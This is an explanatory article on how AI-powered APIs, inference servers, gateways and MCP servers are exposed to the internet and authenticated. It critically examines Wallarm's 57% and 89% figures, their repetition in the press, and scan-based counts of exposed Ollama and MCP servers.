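# How often AI-powered APIs are exposed to the internet, and what surveys of their security find

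## What an AI-powered API is and how access to it is controlled

An application programming interface, or API, is a set of addresses and message formats that lets one program use another. An AI-powered API gives programs access to an AI model, or to a tool or data store connected to one. A bank's chatbot depends on such an API, as does a hobbyist's chat window for a model downloaded to a home computer, though the hobbyist may never notice it.

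Security companies and academic groups have tried to measure how many AI-powered APIs a stranger can reach over the internet, and how many of those then grant the stranger access. Their results differ widely. The most quoted figures, from the security company Wallarm, depend on how "externally accessible" and "weakly authenticated" are defined. Both terms are easier to understand after seeing how a single request works.

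### One request, there and back

To send a greeting to Claude, the model that the company Anthropic sells, a program connects to Anthropic's server on port 443. A port is a number that identifies which program on a computer should receive an incoming connection, and 443 is the usual one for encrypted web traffic.

Anthropic's *Authentication* shows what the program then sends. The first line is `POST /v1/messages`. POST means the program is submitting data, and `/v1/messages` is the endpoint, the one address within the API that accepts conversations. A few labelled lines called headers follow, and one of them, `Authorization: Bearer` plus a secret string, contains the credential. The body comes last. It names the model, limits the reply to 1,024 tokens (fragments of words) and contains the text "Hello, Claude".

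The server checks the key. If the key has expired, the server returns an error with the status code 401 and does not pass the greeting to the model. If the key is valid, the model generates an answer and the server returns it as structured text, in a field named `content`.

OpenAI's *API Overview* also lists an endpoint that returns the available models, others that generate text, and a separate administrative group for managing users, projects and keys. Servers that people run themselves often offer more functions. Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, collected endpoints from the manuals of 15 frameworks for running language models and found some for deleting models and uploading files.

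The same greeting sent to Ollama, a popular program for running downloaded models, looks almost identical. It goes to port 11434 and the endpoint `/api/generate`, with a model name and a prompt in the body, but it includes no credential because Ollama's local API does not require one. Ollama also hosts this API on its own website, where a key is required. Identifying the software that answers a request is therefore not enough to tell whether the caller needs a credential.

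### Five things that go by the name

Model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic intend their hosted APIs to be reachable from anywhere on the internet, so their exposure is not a notable finding. An intruder needs a customer's key, and can then use the model at that customer's expense. An administrator's key is more valuable to an intruder because it gives access to the endpoints that manage the organisation's users and other keys.

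A company that builds a shopping assistant on such an API, for example, puts its own application between the customer and the API. The customer's browser calls the application's back end, which runs on the company's servers, holds the provider's key and calls the model. Anthropic recommends this arrangement because anyone who opens a web page can read a key written into its code. The company wants customers to reach the back end, though it may require them to log in first. Someone who gets around the login can use the model at the company's expense and request anything the back end can fetch, which might include other people's orders.

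An inference server is software that runs a model on hardware the operator owns or rents. Examples include Ollama and vLLM, which is built for high throughput. The server is meant for the operator, colleagues and the organisation's other programs, so a stranger usually has no legitimate reason to use it. According to Hou and colleagues, a stranger could use an open Ollama server's graphics processors for free, copy or delete its models and, in some versions, exploit a software flaw to run code on the machine.

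Such a server can still accept some requests without a key after its operator sets one. According to vLLM's *Security*, the program's key option protects only endpoints whose paths begin with `/v1` or one of three other prefixes. The server requires no key for `/invocations`, which gives access to the same model; `/pause`, which stops the server from generating text; or `/update_weights`, which can change the model itself. A tester who tries only `/invocations` will therefore record that the server requires no key, even though `/v1/models` requires one.

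Large organisations often use several providers and send their requests through an AI gateway. LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, gives an organisation's applications a single address, passes each request to whichever provider runs the chosen model, and returns the answer in a common format. The gateway needs the providers' keys to do this. Only the organisation's staff and software should be able to reach it. An intruder who takes it over may get the keys to every provider account it uses, along with any logs of what employees have asked.

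In the last of the five, the AI application makes the call instead of receiving it. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, the application calls an MCP server that offers it tools or data, such as a calendar, a code repository or a customer database. Some MCP servers run on the user's own computer, where the AI application starts them and exchanges messages with them directly, without any network port. Others run remotely and accept web requests, so they need the same protection as any web service.

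An intruder who connects to an MCP server can do whatever its tools allow. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a server that a company meant for internal use but left without a login. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 customer records containing names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. Most of the other open servers in the study's sample were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data.

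### Who can connect

Access to an API depends first on whether a connection can reach the server, and only then on credentials. A computer usually has several network interfaces, such as Wi-Fi and a wired connection, each with its own address. When a server program starts, it binds to an address and accepts only connections that arrive there. The address 127.0.0.1, also called localhost, refers to the computer itself, so a program bound to it accepts connections only from programs on the same machine. A program bound to 0.0.0.0 accepts connections on every interface the computer has.

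Ollama binds to 127.0.0.1 by default, and the operator can change this through the `OLLAMA_HOST` setting. Hou and colleagues write that Ollama exposes its API publicly by default, which its documentation contradicts. Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026), in *InferD*, a paper on decoy AI servers, describe the default correctly but call network-wide exposure "the recommended deployment posture". That seems too strong, since Ollama's help page presents changing the address as the answer for users who ask how to expose the program on their network. However, the page uses 0.0.0.0 as its example for both Mac and Linux, with no reminder there that the local API has no login, so people could easily end up with an open server by copying it.

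There are good reasons to run a server on 0.0.0.0. NCI Frederick's *Using Ollama as an LLM endpoint on FRCE*, a guide from a US cancer research laboratory, includes a script that starts Ollama with this setting on one node of a computing cluster. The setting does not by itself expose a server to the internet. A laptop at home normally has only a private address, and the household router does not pass on connections that were not requested from inside the network. On a rented cloud machine with a public address, the same setting can make the server reachable worldwide within seconds, unless something blocks incoming connections.

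The usual way to restrict network access to an API is a firewall, which drops connections based on their port or sender. vLLM's developers advise operators to block every port except the API's, because PyTorch, a library that vLLM relies on, opens its own service that listens on all network interfaces by default. An operator may therefore be exposing a port without knowing it exists.

A virtual private network (VPN) joins chosen machines in an encrypted network with private addresses. Employees can then use a model server from anywhere, while a scan of the public internet finds no open port. *Remote Ollama access via Tailscale or WireGuard, no public ports* explains how Tailscale can limit a user's access to a single port on a machine. The same guide warns that a setting typed into a terminal may not apply to Ollama when it runs as a background service, so an operator can be wrong about what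 the server is doing.

A reverse proxy, which accepts connections on behalf of another server and forwards them, can either restrict access to that server or expose it to the internet. vLLM's developers recommend using one that allows only an approved list of endpoints and checks credentials itself. Ollama's help page, however, gives a configuration for the proxy program Nginx that accepts web traffic on port 80 and forwards it to port 11434 on localhost without checking credentials. Tunnelling services such as ngrok can also expose a server by giving a local port a public web address. In both cases, strangers may be able to use Ollama even though it is still bound to 127.0.0.1, its default address.

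### Credentials

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorisation determines what that caller may do. A service can authenticate callers correctly but fail at authorisation, for example by checking every employee's password and then letting each of them read everyone's files.

LiteLLM's gateway separates authentication from authorisation. An administrator uses a master key to create "virtual keys" for people or applications, and LiteLLM's *Virtual Keys* shows a request that limits a new key to two named models. The key authenticates its holder, while the list of models and any budget or rate limit determine what the holder may do. Hosted APIs have similar limits. A key for Anthropic's API may cover a single workspace, and a caller who requests a workspace the key doesn't cover gets the same "not found" error as for one that doesn't exist, so the caller can't tell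 whether the workspace exists.

Basic HTTP authentication is the oldest method still in common use. The program joins a username and password with a colon, encodes them in Base64 and sends the result in the `Authorization` header of every request. Anyone can decode Base64 without a key, so the password is protected in transit only if the connection is encrypted.

A static key is a long random string that grants access until someone revokes it. It is a bearer credential, which means that anyone who holds it can use it, and the server cannot tell the owner from a thief by the key alone. The keys for Ollama's hosted service never expire. Anthropic lets customers choose a lifetime of three hours or more when they create a key, or choose "Never", though an organisation can disable the "Never" option. Customers can also restrict the network addresses from which a key works. A key with these limits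 is still static, because the client sends the same string with every request, but a thief who finds a copy in an old file is less likely to be able to use it.

Short-lived tokens usually expire within minutes or hours. Many are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), small blocks of data that record who issued them, whom they represent and normally when they expire. A digital signature makes tampering detectable. JWTs are not always short-lived, since an issuer can sign one that lasts ten years. A program running on Amazon's or Google's cloud can obtain a JWT from that cloud, send it to Anthropic and receive a temporary access token, which the client software renews as needed. OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange* describes an equivalent process. This leaves no permanent key for the model API that could leak, although, as Anthropic points out, a permanent password one step earlier in the chain can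 undo the benefit.

OAuth lets a user authorize one program to act on another service without giving it their password. The program sends the user to the service's login page, where the user agrees to certain permissions. The service then returns a one-time code, which the program exchanges for a token limited to those permissions. Programs on a user's device cannot keep a secret reliably, so they add a step called PKCE. The program generates a random value and sends only a scrambled version of it at the start, then sends the original when it redeems the code, so someone who intercepts only the code cannot use it. Remote MCP servers use OAuth to connect AI applications to users' accounts, under rules that have changed several times since 2024.

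### CVE numbers, severity scores and the KEV catalog

Credentials do not protect an API if the software that checks them has a flaw, as the LiteLLM gateway had in 2026. The gateway inserted the caller's key directly into the text of a database query, so an attacker could send database commands in place of a key and read the gateway's database without logging in. *CVE-2026-42208 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, warns that this could give access to the credentials the gateway manages. LiteLLM's developers fixed the flaw in version 1.83.7.

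The number in that title is a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, a public name for one disclosed vulnerability. Software vendors, open-source projects, research groups and other authorised bodies assign the numbers. A CVE refers to a flaw in a product, so it does not show how many machines run that product. A server that its operator has left open may not have a CVE.

CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates severity from 0 to 10. Under its two latest versions, NVD calls scores from 7.0 to 8.9 high and those from 9.0 critical. GitHub, which assigned the LiteLLM flaw its CVE number, scored it 9.3, largely because an attacker could exploit it over the network, with little difficulty and no account. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that since April 2026 NVD staff no longer routinely add a second score when the assigning body has given one, so a count of "critical"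 flaws now depends more on many different scorers.

The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, records flaws with evidence of attacks or attempted attacks, which a high score alone does not show. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for a listing: a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. Exploitation includes failed attempts and attacks on a honeypot, a decoy set up to record intruders, but not scanning for vulnerable machines. CISA added the LiteLLM flaw on 8 May 2026 and set 11 May as the deadline for dealing with it.

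A month later CISA (2026) changed the rules for which flaws US federal agencies patch first. Agencies no longer have to use CVSS, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*. They now consider whether the flaw is in the KEV catalog, whether the whole attack could be automated, how much control it would give the attacker, and whether the affected system can be reached from the public internet.

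## The most quoted figures: 57% externally accessible, 89% weakly authenticated

Wallarm, which sells software that finds a company's APIs and blocks attacks on them, published its *Annual 2025 API ThreatStats Report* at the end of January 2025. The report found that in 2024, 57% of AI-powered APIs were externally accessible, 89% relied on weak authentication and 11% used methods Wallarm considers robust. It gives static keys and basic HTTP authentication as examples of weak methods, and bearer tokens and JWTs that expire as examples of robust ones. Static keys are not always a serious weakness, though.

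The figures appear in two short passages, and only the second includes a source, "Wallarm's customer data". This is data that a security vendor observes on its customers' systems, unlike an internet scan, which anyone can run from outside, or a questionnaire, which records what people answer.

Wallarm also describes the 57% differently in the two passages, calling the APIs "externally accessible" in the first and accessible to external users, often without protections such as a VPN, in the second. A VPN would protect an inference server that an engineer exposed by accident, but a shopping assistant has to be open to the public. The 57% presumably includes both kinds of API, and Wallarm does not say how many there are of each, so the figure can't be read as the share exposed by mistake.

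### What Wallarm does not disclose

Wallarm does not say how many customers or APIs the percentages are based on. It also does not describe the customers' industries, sizes or countries, and gives no dates more precise than 2024.

It also does not explain how it decided that an API was AI-powered. A strict rule would count only endpoints that pass prompts to a model, while a loose one might count every API of any application with an AI feature. If an online shop added a chatbot, the strict rule would count one AI-powered API and the loose rule perhaps hundreds, including those for product search, the basket and payments. Under the loose rule, the 57% and 89% would mostly describe ordinary web APIs.

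Readers can't judge how precise the figures are without the sample size. If Wallarm had drawn 100 APIs at random, the 95% margin of error around 57% would be about 10 percentage points either way. With 1,000 APIs, it would be about 3 points. The true uncertainty is probably larger than these margins, because APIs at the same company tend to share a login system. One customer with several hundred AI-powered APIs behind the same type of static key could shift the 89% figure on its own.

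It is also unclear whether Wallarm counted APIs or endpoints. It gives the percentages for APIs, then immediately concludes that "the vast majority of endpoints" are vulnerable, although a single API can have dozens of endpoints.

The 89% and the 11% add up to 100%, so Wallarm put every API it counted into one of the two groups. Some AI-powered APIs require no credential, and neither group obviously fits them. Wallarm may have counted them as weak, left them out or found none. The 89% therefore doesn't show how many AI-powered APIs a stranger could use without a key, though readers have often taken it that way.

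Sorting the remaining APIs into weak and robust is difficult. Someone who watches traffic can decode a JWT and read its expiry time, but a static key sent in the same `Authorization: Bearer` header looks like a random string, and so do many short-lived tokens. To tell static keys from short-lived tokens, Wallarm would have had to watch whether the same string kept working for weeks, or look at each customer's settings. The company does not describe how it did this.

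The report's methodology section explains how Wallarm ranked the ten most important types of API vulnerability, not how it produced the 57%, 89% and 11% figures. For the ranking, staff matched each CVE to a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to propose groups and reviewed the result. Wallarm writes there that "No proprietary or inaccessible data is used" and that any researcher can replicate the findings. This cannot apply to the three percentages, which come from private systems that outsiders cannot inspect.

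### 89% of which APIs?

In the passage that mentions customer data, Wallarm gives the 57% figure and then writes that "89% of these APIs" rely on weak authentication mechanisms. "These" could mean the externally accessible APIs or all AI-powered APIs.

If the 89% refers only to external APIs, then about 51% of all AI-powered APIs (0.57 × 0.89) are both external and weakly authenticated. The report would contain no information about authentication on the other 43%, the internal APIs.

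If the 89% refers to all AI-powered APIs, then between 46% and 57% of them are both external and weakly authenticated. The share is 46% if every internal API is weakly authenticated, because internal APIs make up 43% of the total and the other 46 points of the 89% must be external. It is 57% if every external API is weakly authenticated.

| Share of all AI-powered APIs | If the 89% refers to external APIs | If the 89% refers to all AI-powered APIs |
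|---|---|---|
| External and weakly authenticated | 51% | 46% to 57% |
| External with robust authentication | 6% | 0% to 11% |
| Internal and weakly authenticated | 0% to 43% | 32% to 43% |
| All weakly authenticated | 51% to 94% | 89% |

By these figures, roughly half of AI-powered APIs are both externally accessible and weakly authenticated, whether the 89% refers to external APIs only or to all AI-powered APIs. The first reading gives 51%, and so does the second if weak authentication is equally common on internal and external APIs. The choice matters much more for internal APIs. If the 89% refers only to external APIs, any share of internal ones could be weakly authenticated. If it refers to all AI-powered APIs, at least about three quarters of internal ones are.

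The second reading is more likely. The report's introduction applies both percentages to "AI-powered APIs", and Wallarm later wrote "89% of AI-powered APIs" on its blog. But the blog is not strong evidence, because the same list changes 57% to "over 57%", so whoever wrote it was not copying the numbers very carefully.

### How the wording changed

Most people who know these figures did not get them from the report itself. CIO Influence's *Wallarm Releases 2025 API ThreatStats Report* reproduces the press release, in which Wallarm's chief executive, Ivan Novikov, gives all three numbers. He says that only 11% "had robust security measures in place", but in the report the 11% refers only to authentication. An API that uses expiring tokens can still lack a rate limit or have a flaw that lets an attacker read its database.

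The press release also contains two small errors that help trace later articles to it. Its subtitle gives the rise in AI vulnerabilities as 1,205%, while its text has the correct 1,025%. It also gives the share of business leaders in Wallarm's questionnaire who had several AI projects as over 53%, while the report has 54%. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Surge Drives Record 1205% Increase in API Vulnerabilities* and BetaNews' *AI use drives APIs to become the main attack surface* repeat both errors. Help Net Security's *89% of AI-powered APIs rely on insecure authentication mechanisms* has the correct rise but repeats the 53%. All three outlets probably worked from the press release, which leaves out the fact that the percentages came from customer data.

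Infosecurity Magazine wrote that 89% of AI-powered APIs "lacked secure authentication". This is correct under Wallarm's definition of secure, but a reader could easily conclude that 89% have no login. The article later uses the clearer phrase "use insecure authentication". BetaNews introduced the whole report as a survey of 200 business leaders, so readers would naturally assume that the 57% and 89% were the leaders' answers.

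The largest change came three months later, in a report from Akamai, a bigger company whose network, by its own account, handles more than a third of the world's web traffic. *State of Apps and API Security 2025* (2025) said that the majority of AI-powered APIs are externally accessible and that "a significant portion" rely on inadequate authentication. It gave no numbers and did not name Wallarm, but Akamai was almost certainly restating Wallarm's result. The page links to two articles about Wallarm's report, one from Help Net Security and the other Security Magazine's *Report finds 1,025% rise in AI vulnerabilities, many tied to APIs* (2025). Akamai's own data for the report consisted of attack alerts from its firewall and a 30-day sample of API security alerts, neither of which would show what share of AI-powered APIs is external or what credentials they accept.

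Akamai nevertheless listed the claim first among the report's key insights, under a heading that describes AI-powered APIs as less secure than others. In a press release of 22 April, Akamai (2025) repeated it among its findings without a source. Journalists then attributed the claim to Akamai. ITPro's *Criminals target APIs as web attacks skyrocket globally* closely followed the press release. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered APIs proving highly vulnerable to attack* went further, describing "the vast majority" of AI-powered APIs as publicly accessible and as "lacking such things as authentication mechanisms".

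By then, 57% was described as a vast majority, and APIs that check a static key were described as checking nothing. Akamai appears to confirm Wallarm's figures, but both seem to rely on the same measurement.

### The case for and against customer data

An internet-wide scan could not have produced the 57% figure. Calculating the share of APIs that are external requires counting the internal ones too, and a scanner can't reach those because they are behind firewalls and VPNs. A vendor whose software runs inside a customer's network can count both kinds.

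Customer data has other advantages over scanning. It covers systems that businesses use every day, whereas a scan counts a bank's model server and a student's forgotten test machine equally. It can also show which credentials legitimate callers send. A 401 error shows that a server requires a credential, but usually not whether the owner's programs use a permanent key or a token that expires in an hour.

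Vendors' tools can also find APIs that their customers have forgotten. Wallarm cites an analysis by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, in which machine-learning tools often found 31% more API endpoints than enterprises had reported. At that rate, companies' own lists would miss nearly a quarter of their endpoints. Cloudflare's figure covers APIs in general, but it is a good reason not to rely on companies' inventories of their AI services.

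The main problem is selection. Wallarm's customers have all decided to pay for API security, and it is hard to know which way this biases the results. The 89% could be too low for businesses as a whole if these companies are more careful than average, or too high if some bought the product because they had already had trouble. Customers may also install the software mainly in front of their public services, which face the most attacks, and this would overrepresent external APIs and inflate the 57%. The sample probably includes almost no hobbyists or small research groups, who run many of the Ollama servers that scanners find.

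Wallarm also has a commercial interest in these findings. In the report, it urges chief information officers to invest in tools that discover and monitor APIs, and on its blog it recommends "API security platforms like Wallarm." This doesn't show that the numbers are false, and a company that sells such tools is also best placed to collect them. But an analyst has to decide what counts as weak authentication, and Wallarm included static keys, the ordinary credential of hosted AI services. It should explain that choice, since it sells security tools.

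Wallarm could publish the number of customers and APIs, the dates and the classification rules without identifying any customers. Akamai disclosed more about its firewall data. It gave the period, January 2023 to December 2024, and the size of the network, about 340,000 servers. It also explained what triggers an alert, so readers can tell what it counted, and warned that an alert does not show whether the attack succeeded. It did not give the number of customers.

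Akamai's later *Apps, APIs, and DDoS 2026* (2026) reports that the company's customers had on average 3,000 APIs containing sensitive data, and that 12% showed security weaknesses, far below the 89% reported for weak authentication. The two results cover different APIs, since Akamai did not restrict its count to AI, and they probably also define weakness differently. If Akamai had counted every static key as a weakness, its share would very likely have been far higher.

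### The questionnaire of 200 leaders

The same report includes a Wallarm survey of 200 leaders of US enterprises. Of these, 63% believed that AI increases the security risk of APIs, 48% said they had introduced specific security controls for AI, and 34% said their controls were lagging behind. Only 12% were waiting for security controls to be ready before deploying AI. More than half (54%) had several AI deployments, and 35% were just beginning to adopt AI.

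If the 200 respondents had been chosen at random, the margin of error would be about 7 points for the first three figures and 5 for the 12%. Wallarm does not describe how it found the respondents or worded the questions, so the real error could be larger.

The 63% figure measures worry, so it may help predict what companies will spend money on, but it cannot show that AI has made their APIs riskier. Respondents may give the same answer because they have read the same alarming headlines.

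The 12% is closer to a fact about behaviour, but Wallarm infers a lot from it, presenting it as part of a trend in which enterprises have "broken or bypassed established security protocols" to deploy AI quickly. Some of the other 88% may have done so, but others may have relied on existing controls or added new ones during the project, without breaking any rules.

Leaders may also be wrong about their own systems. Akamai reports from a separate survey that in 2024, 27% of enterprises had a full list of their APIs and knew which ones expose sensitive data, down from 40% in 2023. Without such a list, a manager cannot be very confident that the company has secured its AI services.

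Survey answers also vary with the respondent's job. TMTPost's *报告：亚太81%企业遭API攻击，AI相关攻击占比升至43%*, a Chinese news item from June 2026, describes an Asia-Pacific study commissioned by Akamai in which 56% of executives thought they could cope with attacks on AI APIs, but only 44% of front-line technical staff did. Wallarm's 200 respondents were all leaders, so its figure of 48% reporting specific controls may be optimistic.

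Questionnaires are still useful for finding out what companies have planned or failed to plan, which scans and traffic data can't show. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running*, reported in November on a newer survey in which a quarter of companies ran AI agents on APIs. Four in ten had not yet worked out how those agents should log in.

The questionnaire answers Wallarm published don't cover how many of a company's AI-powered APIs are external or what credentials they accept. They therefore neither support nor contradict the 57% and 89% figures, although articles often print them side by side with those figures.

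### What the 2026 edition adds

Wallarm's *API ThreatStats Report 2026*, released on 17 February 2026, covers published vulnerabilities, the KEV catalog, 60 breaches, and attacks that Wallarm observed in 2025. It has no new questionnaire and does not update any of the three percentages.

The attack data also comes from Wallarm's customers, and Wallarm again doesn't say how many. It uses the data to rank the ten main types of API risk, whereas the previous year's ranking came from public vulnerability records. Wallarm prints the two rankings side by side as though the differences showed a change in attackers' habits, but some of them may reflect the new method.

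In the 2026 edition, Wallarm found that 59% of API vulnerabilities required no authentication. This is the share of published software flaws, in APIs of every kind, that an attacker can exploit without logging in, like the one in LiteLLM's gateway. It doesn't measure how many APIs operators have left open, so it isn't an update of the 89%.

Wallarm also writes in the new edition that authentication failures cluster around JWTs and bearer tokens rather than older methods, and takes this as a hopeful sign that the newer methods now dominate. That is hard to reconcile with a finding from one year earlier that only 11% of AI-powered APIs used expiring tokens. Both may be true, because the newer observation concerns published flaws in all kinds of APIs. Nobody assigns a CVE number when a developer leaks a static key, so a count of published flaws will tend to make static keys look rarer than they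 are.

A proper update would have to use the same definition of AI as the original, and Wallarm has already changed its definition for vulnerabilities. Wallarm says on its blog that the share of AI vulnerabilities involving APIs fell because its "AI classifications expanded" between the two editions. The services have also changed. MCP was still new at the end of 2024, so the 57% and 89% can include very few MCP servers, if any.

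## What "externally exposed" means and how many AI services are

A service is externally exposed if a computer anywhere on the public internet can connect to it and get a reply. The reply can be an answer from a model, a login page or a 401 error. A server whose firewall admits only one office's address is not exposed, even if the server has a public address. Exposure describes network access at a particular moment, not whether the owner intended it, whether a stranger can use the model or whether the software has a flaw. Censys, a company that scans the internet and sells the results, cautions in its latest annual report that exposure alone does not prove that a system is vulnerable or compromised, according to Hinton (2026), in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw*.

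### Borderline cases

The APIs of OpenAI and other model providers are externally exposed on purpose, but published counts rarely include them. Researchers search for software that people install on their own machines, such as Ollama, so the counts usually cover self-hosted AI software rather than all AI-powered APIs.

A login page in front of a model is harder to classify. Many people install Ollama together with Open WebUI, which gives it a chat page in the browser. If the chat page is open to the internet and Ollama listens only on localhost, the exposed service is Open WebUI, because a stranger can reach its login form but not Ollama's API. Marr's *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, an investigation by the security company Intruder, found more than 12,000 exposed Open WebUI sites, of which only 24 had no login.

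Some services sit behind a content delivery network, such as Cloudflare or Akamai, which accepts visitors' connections and passes them on to the customer's own server. An API behind such a network is exposed because the public can reach it by its domain name, even if the customer's server refuses every other connection. Thousands of sites may share one of the network's addresses, so a scanner that connects to the address without naming a site usually gets an error page. If the customer forgets to restrict the server behind the network, the same API is exposed at two addresses. Cloudflare and Akamai rank second and third, after Amazon, among the organisations hosting the exposed services that Hou and colleagues found, but they may only be accepting connections for models that run elsewhere.

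A count of exposed AI services should leave out honeypots, which are exposed by definition but have no real AI service behind them. Scanners often can't distinguish them from real services.

A home computer that is online for one hour is exposed for that hour. Whether a published count includes it depends on whether a scan reached it during that hour and whether the researchers counted hosts over a single day or a whole year. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) describes a similar case, a server called "mac-bridge" that apparently ran on someone's laptop and was reachable through a Tailscale address, presumably only while the laptop was open. Its tools gave access to a full command shell and the clipboard.

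### How a scan works

Most public servers have an IPv4 address. There are about 4.3 billion of these addresses, each with 65,535 ports for ordinary connections, which makes roughly 280 trillion combinations. Censys scans all of those ports across the whole public IPv4 range. Trying every combination once a day would take more than 3 billion requests a second, so scanning companies check popular ports more often than others.

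For each combination, the scanner sends a short request to open a connection. Usually nothing comes back. If a program accepts the connection, the scanner requests something harmless, such as the program's home page, and stores the reply.

The next step is to identify the software from that reply. An Ollama server replies "Ollama is running", which serves as its fingerprint. Hou and colleagues identified Open WebUI by its page title, and vLLM by its page title plus port 8000. They also used the small icon a browser shows beside a page's title, where a product had a distinctive one.

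A fingerprint can be wrong, so careful researchers check it by sending another request that only the real software would answer properly. Censys requests the list of models from an Ollama server. For MCP, its scanner completes the protocol's opening exchange and requests a list of tools, without running any of them.

Validation can greatly change a total. FoxxeLabs' *2 Million Hosts Exposed* summarises research by TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, which counted about 230,000 servers as having hosted Ollama at some point between September and December 2025. Just over 113,000 answered a status query the way Ollama does. The others may have gone offline, changed address or never run Ollama.

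Finally, the researchers must decide which results are duplicates and remove them. As of 28 April 2026, Censys had found 12,520 MCP services on 8,758 addresses, so counting addresses gives a total 30% lower than counting services. One address led to 177 services, probably because a reverse proxy there forwards requests to many servers. Another 319 services are quite possibly one project, because they had identical tools and names such as "425 Eastside Seattle Civic Agent Network", each with a different local area code.

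Hou and colleagues searched FOFA, a Chinese search engine that indexes the results of its own internet scans, and found 320,102 services in 15 frameworks as of 20 April 2025. Ollama made up 155,423 of these, nearly half. Because the researchers counted services, a machine that exposes both Ollama and Open WebUI appears twice.

### What scans get wrong

Ollama's default port is 11434, but Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found more than a quarter of exposed Ollama servers on other ports. Some used the standard web ports, 80 and 443. Others used ports that looked random or were close to the default, such as 11435, and Censys suspects their owners were trying to hide them. Similarly, longform.social (2026) reports that 79.8% of confirmed Ollama hosts on Shodan, another internet search engine, used port 11434 in May 2026. Hou and colleagues' sample Ollama query includes that port, so it would miss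 servers on other ports.

Loose fingerprints inflate totals. Hou and colleagues' 320,102 services include 24,531 installations of Jupyter Notebook, which people use for all kinds of data analysis, and 4,526 of FastAPI, a toolkit for building web APIs of any kind. Together these make up 9% of the total, and many may have nothing to do with language models.

The same total includes 28,445 copies of Jan, a chat program, which the researchers identified by the word "Jan" in a page's title and by port 3000. If the search accepts part of a title, a page with "January" in its title would match too. The researchers refined their queries and checked a subset of the results by hand, which should have caught the worst mistakes, but their description of the method includes no error rate.

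Correct fingerprint matches can also produce a misleading count. TrendAI found more than 35,000 exposed copies of ComfyUI, a program for building image-generation workflows. According to FoxxeLabs, one cloud provider probably inflated that number by installing ComfyUI automatically beside every inference server. Those copies are real, but they are poor evidence of how many people chose to run the program.

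Decoys had a larger effect in Censys' data. On one day in September 2025, Censys found Ollama on 21,100 hosts. More than half were in a single Amazon network, and over 70% of those ran 49 or more services. At Hetzner, a German hosting company, no host ran more than 26. People who run a model server rarely run 48 other public services on the same machine, whereas a decoy may answer on dozens of ports to attract as many attackers as possible. Censys removed every host with more than 45 services, which left about 10,600.

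That rule halved the count. It is sensible, but it would miss a decoy that imitates only Ollama and wrongly exclude a real machine that runs many services. Some decoys can be recognised only by a person who reads what they offer. Censys found an MCP server named "prod-corp-mcp-server" on 18 hosts, advertising a production database's settings and numerous API keys. It looked like a serious leak until Censys noticed that none of the data seemed genuine.

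Addresses also move between machines. Many home internet providers change a household's address from time to time, and a cloud company can reassign a former customer's address to someone else. Over ten months, a home server whose address changes every week would look like about 42 hosts, while two unrelated cloud servers that use the same address in turn would look like one.

Shared hosting hides some services from scans that use only IP addresses. In Censys' MCP data, 38.5% of services answered only if the request included the right hostname.

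A scan of IPv4 also misses machines that have only an IPv6 address, and the IPv6 range is far too large to scan in full. Scans can't reach private networks, and some operators block the scanning companies. The biggest gap is probably custom software. A shop's AI assistant has an API that the shop's own developers wrote, perhaps at an endpoint called `/chat`, and its replies may look like those of any other web API. Wallarm can in principle recognise such an API from the prompts in its customers' traffic, but an outside scanner has no known response pattern to look for. A scan can therefore overstate the number of Ollama servers and still miss most of the AI-powered APIs that businesses run.

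### Searching by name, and the "1 million exposed AI services"

Certificate transparency logs are another way to find services. The authority that issues a website's encryption certificate normally records it in a public log, so that the site's owner can notice if someone else obtains a certificate in the site's name. Anyone can search these logs for hostnames.

Intruder searched for names beginning with `ai.` or `llm.`, and for others associated with popular self-hosted AI software. Searching by name can find services that a scan by address misses, because shared servers and content networks require a hostname. But it misses many servers, because people who start Ollama on a rented machine often don't give it a name. More than 210,000 of Hou and colleagues' 320,102 services had no valid domain. Individual names are also missing from certificate logs when one certificate covers every name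 under a domain.

Marr writes that the search found just over 2 million hosts with about 1 million exposed services. Since each service belongs to one host, at least about half of the hosts had no exposed service. Marr also warns that the method depends on how people name things and yields "merely a slice of what's out there".

The Hacker News then published an article by Intruder with a headline about "1 million exposed AI services". The article mentions the certificate logs but omits the warning and doesn't explain that Intruder selected the hosts by name. FoxxeLabs later used the larger number in the title of its summary and changed 2 million hosts to 2 million exposed hosts.

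The million services were on hosts with AI-related names, but they were not necessarily AI services. A company might use `ai.example.com` for a page that advertises its products, and the web server behind that page would count as a service. Marr reports more than 5,200 Ollama servers, 12,000 copies of Open WebUI, and 2,650 copies of Flowise and 300 of Langflow, which are both tools for building AI applications. These add up to about 20,000, or 2% of the million. Intruder also found n8n, a program for automating work between applications, and many less common AI tools, but gives no numbers for them. The true share of AI services is therefore higher than 2%, though probably well below 100%.

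The million covers only hosts whose owners chose names that suggest AI, so it isn't an estimate of the worldwide total either. Intruder found 5,200 Ollama servers, about half as many as Censys found on one day after removing likely decoys.

### How many Ollama servers?

Published totals for Ollama differ widely. Those in the table below range from about 5,000 to 230,000.

| Source | Date or period | What was counted | Total |
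|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | 20 April 2025 | Services in FOFA's index | 155,423 |
| Censys | One day in September 2025 | Hosts | 21,100 |
| Censys | The same day | Hosts, without likely decoys | 10,600 |
| FoxxeLabs, from TrendAI | September to December 2025 | Servers that hosted Ollama at some point | About 230,000 |
| FoxxeLabs, from TrendAI | September to December 2025 | Servers confirmed by a status query | Over 113,000 |
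| Marr | Not given | Servers on hosts with AI-related names | Over 5,200 |
| longform.social | 11 May 2026 | Hosts in Shodan and Censys | 25,000 to 30,000 |

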